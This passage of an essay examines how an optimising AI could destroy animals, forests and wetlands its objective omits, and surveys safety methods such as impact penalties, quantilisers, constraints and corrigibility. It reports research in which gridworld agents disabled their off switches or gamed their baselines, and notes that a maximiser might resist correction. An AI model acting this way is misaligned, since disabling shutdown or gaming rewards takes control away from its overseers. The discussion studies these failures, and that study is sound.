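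This is a good reason not to kill the frogs, but an optimiser could end the wetland's wildlife without killing any animals, by giving them all contraceptives. Anyone who still objects has to appeal to something besides the animals' interest in staying alive, such as the good lives later frogs might have had or the value of the species itself. Ending wildlife would also be very hard to undo if the lives turned out to have been good. Browning and Veit prefer improving bad lives where possible, because that creates good experiences as well as removing bad ones.

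People could spread life to other planets by seeding them with microbes, which is called directed panspermia, or by building whole ecosystems there. Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, explain that anyone who values life as such has reason to do this, because it would make life more abundant and protect it from extinction on Earth. But if sentient animals evolved there, they could suffer on an astronomical scale. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, explains that for someone who cares only about welfare, leaving a planet lifeless is better if evolution produces more suffering than happiness. He leaves open whether that view is right, and thinks it may be wise to wait for better answers, though not for too long. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* adds that the case for seeding depends partly on whether life is already common in our region of the universe.

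*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues for holding off on seeding planets with life because humanity can always do it later but could hardly remove life that had spread across a planet. A superintelligence might be able to remove it, but every objection to ending wildlife on Earth would then apply there too. A superintelligence that maximised the welfare of all sentient beings probably wouldn't choose frogs for its new planets anyway, since other minds might get more welfare from the same resources.

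### Whether a forest can be harmed

None of these totals includes the reeds, which presumably feel nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if possible. There are no other people left for him to harm. Routley expected most people to think the man was acting wrongly, and took this as evidence that an ethics concerned only with humans leaves something out.

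Those who think that only sentient beings can be harmed can explain the objection by saying that the man takes good lives away from animals. But if the animals had already died out and he were cutting down the last forest, many people would still object, although no sentient being would be worse off. They may be objecting to his character, as they might if someone burned down a library for fun in a world with no readers left. That may well explain the reaction, but it gives an optimiser no reason to spare the forest, because a machine that cuts down trees to make paperclips isn't acting out of spite.

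Paul Taylor offered a more direct reason in *Respect for Nature* (1986), arguing that every living thing has a good of its own. A reed grows, repairs itself and reproduces, so a drought is bad for it whether or not it feels anything. Taylor held that all living things have equal inherent worth, a view known as biocentrism, and that we should generally leave wild ones alone.

Peter Singer replies that talk of a plant's own good is only a metaphor, and that we might as well say the good of a guided missile is to blow itself up with its target. Taylor thought organisms differ from machines because a machine's goals come from whoever built it. This distinguishes plants from missiles, but it doesn't explain why a goal should matter morally if no one feels anything when it fails. People who share Taylor's starting point may not think this needs explaining.

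Maximising biocentric value would be disastrous. If an optimiser counted every organism equally and added them up, the bacteria in a spoonful of soil would outweigh all the trees in a large forest, and the optimiser might replace a wetland with vats of bacteria to increase the total. Taylor avoided this result because he described duties of respect instead of a total to increase. An optimiser could follow those duties only as constraints on what it maximises.

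Leopold's land ethic, from *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), applies to whole ecosystems. Under it, an act is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of soil, water, plants and animals, and wrong if it tends otherwise. A wetland therefore counts directly, while a particular frog matters mainly for its part in the whole, and shooting deer can be right if it saves a hillside.

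Humans damage ecosystems more than deer do, so an optimiser that followed Leopold's rule literally might get rid of most of us. Horta mentions one writer, Pentti Linkola, who defended killing people on a massive scale to protect the environment. Horta observes that most people who profess such principles apply them only where they don't conflict with human interests, and he thinks this shows prejudice against other species. It could also show that they value people, animals and ecosystems all at once, in which case none of these values would be safe to maximise alone.

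### How concern for every animal can clear a forest

An objective that counts every sentient being still has no term for trees, so the theorem on omitted attributes applies to them as it did to the frogs under a humans-only goal. The optimiser will remove trees if they take up land that could support more welfare and it can remove them without reducing welfare.

Suppose 1,000 birds live in a 100-hectare forest and would be just as happy in a one-hectare aviary. An optimiser that counts only the birds' welfare could move them into an aviary, clear the forest and build 99 more aviaries for another 99,000 birds. The forest would disappear as completely as if the optimiser had counted only people who wanted the land for houses.

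Browning and Veit come close to this idea when they discuss how to create as many happy animals as possible. They suggest finding out which creatures provide the most welfare per unit of resources, and note that we could keep large colonies of happy mice for far less money than farming costs. They also allow that it might be worth having fewer humans in order to have more dogs. They present these as possibilities for research, and mention that using less farmland would leave more habitat for wild animals. A strict maximiser would have no reason to leave that land as habitat if mouse colonies produced more welfare there.

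A forest might even be safer with an optimiser that counted only people than with one that also counted animals. Many people love forests for their own sake, but a bird presumably wants food, safety and company, which it could get without a forest.

### The simulated forest

Only some of the reasons people love forests require a real forest, though. Suppose a superintelligence can replace a forest with a simulation that runs on a small computer, and visitors can't tell the difference by sight, sound, smell or touch. Reducing Suffering's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* notes that some futurists already imagine virtual worlds containing wild animals.

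Suppose also that 1,000 people care about the forest. Of these, 900 want to walk among trees and hear birdsong, and 100 want the forest itself to exist whether or not they ever visit it. Other people would gain 300 units from building on the land.

If the objective measures how satisfied people feel, the optimiser builds on the land, runs the simulation and makes sure the 100 never find out. If it measures whether people's wishes come true, deceiving the 100 doesn't help, and the result depends on how strong their wishes are. At 2 units each, their wishes count for 200 and the optimiser clears the forest, but at 4 units each they count for 400 and it keeps the forest. The other 900 make no difference in either case because the simulation gives them everything they want, so a survey that found 1,000 people who loved the forest would greatly overstate how safe it was.

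The 100 need not be irrational. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in *Faking Nature* (1982) that a restored landscape is like a forged painting, because part of what we value is how the original came to exist. A simulated forest would lack that history even if it copied every leaf. But this argument protects the forest only as long as enough people care about its history, and children who grew up with the simulation might see no point in keeping the original. Extrapolating people's wishes would at least mean consulting versions of them who knew which forest was real, though some of those versions might still accept a perfect copy.

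The simulation might also be better for animals, depending on how detailed it is. If the simulated frogs can feel, the simulation reproduces whatever suffering the real forest contained, and anyone can copy it as easily as a file. If they feel nothing, someone with the bleak view of wild lives could prefer the simulation to the forest. Taylor and Leopold would have reason to reject both versions, since neither contains anything alive.

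## Limits on optimisation that would protect what the goal omits

Designers could keep adding terms to the objective to cover frogs, forests or the wishes of the dead. They could also limit what the optimiser does, so that it spares at least some of the things they forgot or never cared about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a robot that keeps every attribute missing from its proxy goal at its current level. If the proxy scores the other attributes as the human would, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. Suppose people use 40 units of land, nature has 40, and 20 are bare. If true value is ln h + ln n, where h is people's land and n is nature's, the robot can raise it from 7.38 to 7.78 by giving people the bare land while leaving nature's alone. But the robot has to know what to leave alone, and designers who could list all of it could have included it in the objective.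 Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of change that don't need a list.

### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes the world:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is the state designers compare the world with, such as how it would be if the agent had done nothing. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty.

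Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured deviation by the options an agent loses. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. If the world is in state c and the baseline is b, relative reachability is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all N possible states s. Suppose there are four states, and R is 1 for any state the agent can reach at all. If it could reach all four from the baseline but only two after draining a wetland, d is 2/4, or 0.5. A cruder measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Any irreversible act then incurs the maximum penalty, so an optimiser that was going to drain one wetland might as well drain a hundred.

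Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. Designers give the agent some extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them. The reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on extra goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three extra goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. After draining the wetland it could score 4, 10 and 13. The changes add up to 9, and 9/30 is 0.3, so with λ at 1 the agent drains the wetland only if that adds more than 0.3 to its task reward.

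The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve the extra goals as well as losses. Otherwise an agent whose operators were about to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on only increases what it can achieve. The extra goals can be random, since breaking things tends to make many different goals harder. In the tests, five random goals were enough.

Both teams tested their penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds with a few dozen possible states. In one, the agent has to reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. The main version of attainable utility preservation did best in all five of its test worlds, while an agent without a penalty failed three. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested the approach in a game with billions of states,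 where an agent can disturb patterns of living cells just by approaching them. The penalty cut side effects to between 28% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's, depending on the task, but the agent stopped moving when the penalty was strong enough.

Later experiments show the same tension between preventing harm and getting agents to act. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on a penalty, with no reward for the task, never completed it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that do one another favours, which can sometimes harm an absent team. A penalty for this harm cut the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer of these risky favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The frogs are in much the same position as the absent team, except that the researchers included the team's losses in the penalty.

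A general penalty for closing off possible futures could protect a wetland that nobody thought of, because draining it would close off many of them. The penalty also wouldn't depend on which animals a model tends to spare. In *HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals that their score ignores, every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

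*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A frog's death incurs a penalty only if it changes what the agent could do later. A superintelligence that could rebuild a wetland from a scan and stock it with new frogs would lose few options by draining it, so the penalty would be small. It might protect the species fairly well, but not the frogs now living in the wetland.

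A penalty on change can also favour the wrong changes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose AI loses reward according to the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. The paper adds that the useful range of λ, the weight on the penalty, can be very small, so a designer who lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

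Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ automatically. It rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a chosen target. But this only covers harm that somebody counts. If nobody counts frog deaths, λ falls after an outcome that harms only frogs.

### Whether a penalty on change would preserve suffering

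Lindner and colleagues note that impact penalties assume the world already suits human preferences. The world is much worse for chickens in crowded sheds, but an agent with such a penalty would lose reward for closing a factory farm, just as it would for draining a wetland. It would also have a reason not to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

Whether the agent would also stop other people from closing farms depends on the baseline it compares the world with. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Some agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another gridworld, agents were rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt. Some used what would have happened if they had done nothing as their baseline, and these agents rescued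 the vase, collected their reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Agents with these baselines would have the same incentives when dealing with farms.

| What the AI compares the world with | If people start closing farms | If the AI closes farms on request |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the AI started | It has a reason to stop them | It has a reason to reopen them afterwards |
| The world if the AI had never acted | It has no reason to interfere | It has a reason to reopen them afterwards |
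| The world if the AI did nothing at this step | It has no reason to interfere | It pays the penalty once and leaves them closed |

The last baseline is the best of these for animals. It leaves people free to end factory farming themselves. They could also tell the AI to end it if they made the reward larger than the penalty, just as an agent asked to make an omelette should still break eggs. But without instructions the AI would have no reason to end factory farming or suffering in the wild, so animals would again depend on human concern.

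Designers could give the AI more freedom to improve things by penalising only actions that remove options. In some of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, however, agents with this kind of penalty disabled their off switches.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an AI that already runs something. If an AI driving a car stops steering, the car crashes, so the AI incurs no penalty for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. Similarly, an AI that controls the ventilation in a chicken shed might kill the birds without penalty if they would have suffocated had the AI done nothing.

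### Choosing from the top one per cent

A quantiliser limits how hard a system searches for a high score. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem it addresses using the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash.

Designers give a quantiliser a base distribution D, which is the probability that, say, human experts would make each plan. The quantiliser ranks the plans by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. When q is 1, it imitates the experts, and as q approaches 0, it gets closer to always picking their highest-scoring plan.

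Suppose the experts' plans leave nature between 20 and 80 of the 100 units of land, with every amount equally likely. A maximiser of human land that could choose any plan would leave nature 1 unit. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks from the 1% of expert plans that are best for people, which leave nature between 20 and 20.6 units.

Discarding the other plans makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If C(a) is the harm from plan a, which can't be negative, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks it, then

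expected harm = Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × C(a) = (1/q) × the experts' expected harm

With q at 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the harm expected from the experts. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is, so it covers harm to frogs as well as to people.

If one expert plan in a million would destroy every wetland on Earth, the quantiliser would pick such a plan at most once in 10,000 choices. But people often drain single wetlands. If 2% of expert plans drain a particular wetland, the bound is 200%, which rules out nothing. Draining frees land for people, so these plans could easily fill the top 1%, and the quantiliser would then drain that wetland every time.

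*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but leaves open where a trustworthy heap would come from. According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, people may forget to list some failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for stock market crashes but false for harm to animals, which people cause all the time and rarely list as a failure. A quantiliser would therefore guard against catastrophes that hardly anyone would plan, while copying ordinary practices such as factory farming.

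The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If a system quantilises each of ten steps separately, a whole sequence can be up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it would be for the experts. Designers can avoid this by having the system choose among complete plans, but then they need a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure because it would reduce performance too much. A company that used it might lose to competitors that didn't. But stronger optimisation isn't always better, even for the company. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines systems that generate several answers and use the one that scores best on an imperfect measure. True quality first rises and then falls as the number of answers grows, and relying less on the measure gives better results.

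Cross and colleagues also favour quantilisers, partly because people who discover a mistake might find them easier to redirect than a maximiser, which could try to prevent the correction.

### Rules that no benefit outweighs

As with forced labour, a finite penalty fails once the gains are large enough, whereas a constraint holds however large they are. Suppose people and nature share 100 units of land, h for people and n for nature, and designers want nature to keep 30. They could have the system maximise ln h on condition that n is at least 30, or maximise ln h + n/70. Both give a 70/30 split, because when people have 70 units, the marginal value of land under the second formula is 1/70 whether it goes to people or to nature.

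If an invention then makes land twice as valuable to people, the weighted objective becomes 2 ln h + n/70. Every unit of land now adds more to the objective if it goes to people than if it goes to nature, so nature falls to its minimum of 1. The constraint would still keep 30 units for nature. A rule that reserved Earth for the life already on it would work in the same way.

In *Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, the system first rules out actions that would harm those it is supposed to protect, then pursues its own objective among the actions that remain. An earlier method puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without exceeding an allowed loss of performance. With an allowance of 5%, an optimiser that could get 99 of 100 units of land for people would accept 94, leaving about 6 for nature.

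Constraints can also forbid too much. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that must always be able to restore its starting state could never make an omelette, however large the reward.

Uncertainty makes constraints harder to write. Almost anything a superintelligence built would have some small chance of killing a frog, so a rule against any risk would forbid nearly everything. Designers could instead forbid any act with more than a 1% chance of destroying the wetland. The system could then perform 100 acts with a 0.9% chance each, and if those chances were independent, the total chance of destroying the wetland would be 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. A cap on the total risk over the system's lifetime would prevent this. But a system that had reached the cap might be forbidden to fight a fire in the wetland, because firefighting is risky too.

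A rule's demands can also conflict. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two wetlands, depending on whether the system opens a sluice gate. If the rule forbids letting any wetland be destroyed, both choices break it. If the rule covers only what the system does itself, the system must leave the gate closed even when this destroys the larger wetland. Designers could tell it to compare the losses, but that brings back the trade-offs they wrote the rule to prevent.

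### Boundaries between beings with different values

People already have rules for living alongside others whose aims they don't share. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that these rules differ in kind from anything a pure maximiser would follow. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. A strict utilitarian with enough power would turn the garages into something that produced more pleasure, while a liberal would leave the paperclip lovers alone as long as they hurt nobody. Carlsmith thinks being nice includes giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and respecting the boundaries around their bodies, homes and property.

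He distinguishes between taking what others have and getting a bigger share of what nobody has. If peaceful paperclip lovers came to own almost everything in space, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, but very different from killing everyone. But respect for property wouldn't be enough to keep anyone alive. Nobody owns the Sun, so a system that respected only property could surround it with collectors and freeze the Earth.

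Unlike a penalty on change, boundaries needn't protect factory farms. Carlsmith thinks people have no right to abuse their children at home or digital minds on their own computers, and that preventing serious harm can justify crossing a boundary. If chickens have claims of their own, a farmer can't defend how they are treated by pointing out that the shed is private.

The wetland is a harder case. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory but doesn't settle the question. Even if they do, herons violate the frogs' boundaries every day, and an AI could stop them only by violating the herons' boundaries. Carlsmith is open to respecting agents that can't feel anything, but he would decide which ones roughly by how well they can act and think, so the reeds would still get no protection.

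Carlsmith would extend tolerance to AI systems more readily than Yudkowsky does. If intelligent AIs that matter morally already live among us, Carlsmith thinks coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should plausibly include their wishes. If having different values from ours were a reason to leave them out, it would also be a reason to leave out many humans.

### Changing the goal as the world changes

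Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly updating the proxy, assuming that the robot acts slowly and wastes nothing. A robot that might waste resources could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain elsewhere, so the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

They proved a stronger result by combining updates with a limit on impact. At each step, the proxy includes only two attributes, the one that adds the most value for the resources it uses and the one that adds the least, and the robot holds everything else constant. Suppose housing has 60 units of land, farms have 20 and nature has 10, and true value is the sum of the logarithms of these amounts. Another unit of land would add the most value for nature and the least for housing, so the robot gives them 35 units each. Farms now have the least land, so the robot evens out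 farms and housing at 27.5 each. Further steps bring all three closer to 30, the best possible split.

But if the people choosing the proxy care only about housing and farms, the robot doesn't hold nature constant and can take land from nature as well.

### Correctable systems and fixed values

Researchers call a system corrigible if it does what the people in charge of it want and lets them change its goals or switch it off. A system with fixed ethics instead acts on its own values and refuses orders it considers wrong.

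In 2026 Dickens compared how well nonhuman beings would probably fare under each of these designs. He put the chance of a good outcome for them at more than 75% if a superintelligence had something like CEV permanently built in, and at more than 60% if it was correctable. He thought one with today's human values built in would probably not be terrible, but would miss most of what the future could offer.

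Dickens's confidence in CEV comes partly from surveys. In one, 57% of philosophers who work on applied ethics said that eating animals is wrong, compared with 13% of the public. He takes this as evidence that people who think harder about ethics care more about animals. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. He also admits that people who reflected on the conflict between their beliefs and their diets might resolve it by caring less about animals.

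Building values in permanently also locks in any mistakes in them. If designers gave frogs a small fixed weight and scientists later discovered that frogs suffer far more than anyone had thought, nobody could raise the weight. People could raise it in a system that allowed corrections, if they wanted to.

A correctable system serves whoever directs it, and those people could order it to stop taking corrections from anyone else, which would lock in their own values. If there is a 2% chance each decade that the people in charge give an order nobody can undo, the chance that they do so at least once in 500 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An impact penalty would make the system less likely to carry out such orders, but the people in charge could presumably tell it to drop the penalty.

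Dickens mentions a compromise in which the system has a few fixed ethical principles and people can correct it on everything else. A fixed rule against needless cruelty, for example, might protect chickens from bad operators while letting people revise the weight they give to frogs. The designers would still have to get the fixed principles right the first time, including whether cruelty that lowers the price of chicken counts as needless.
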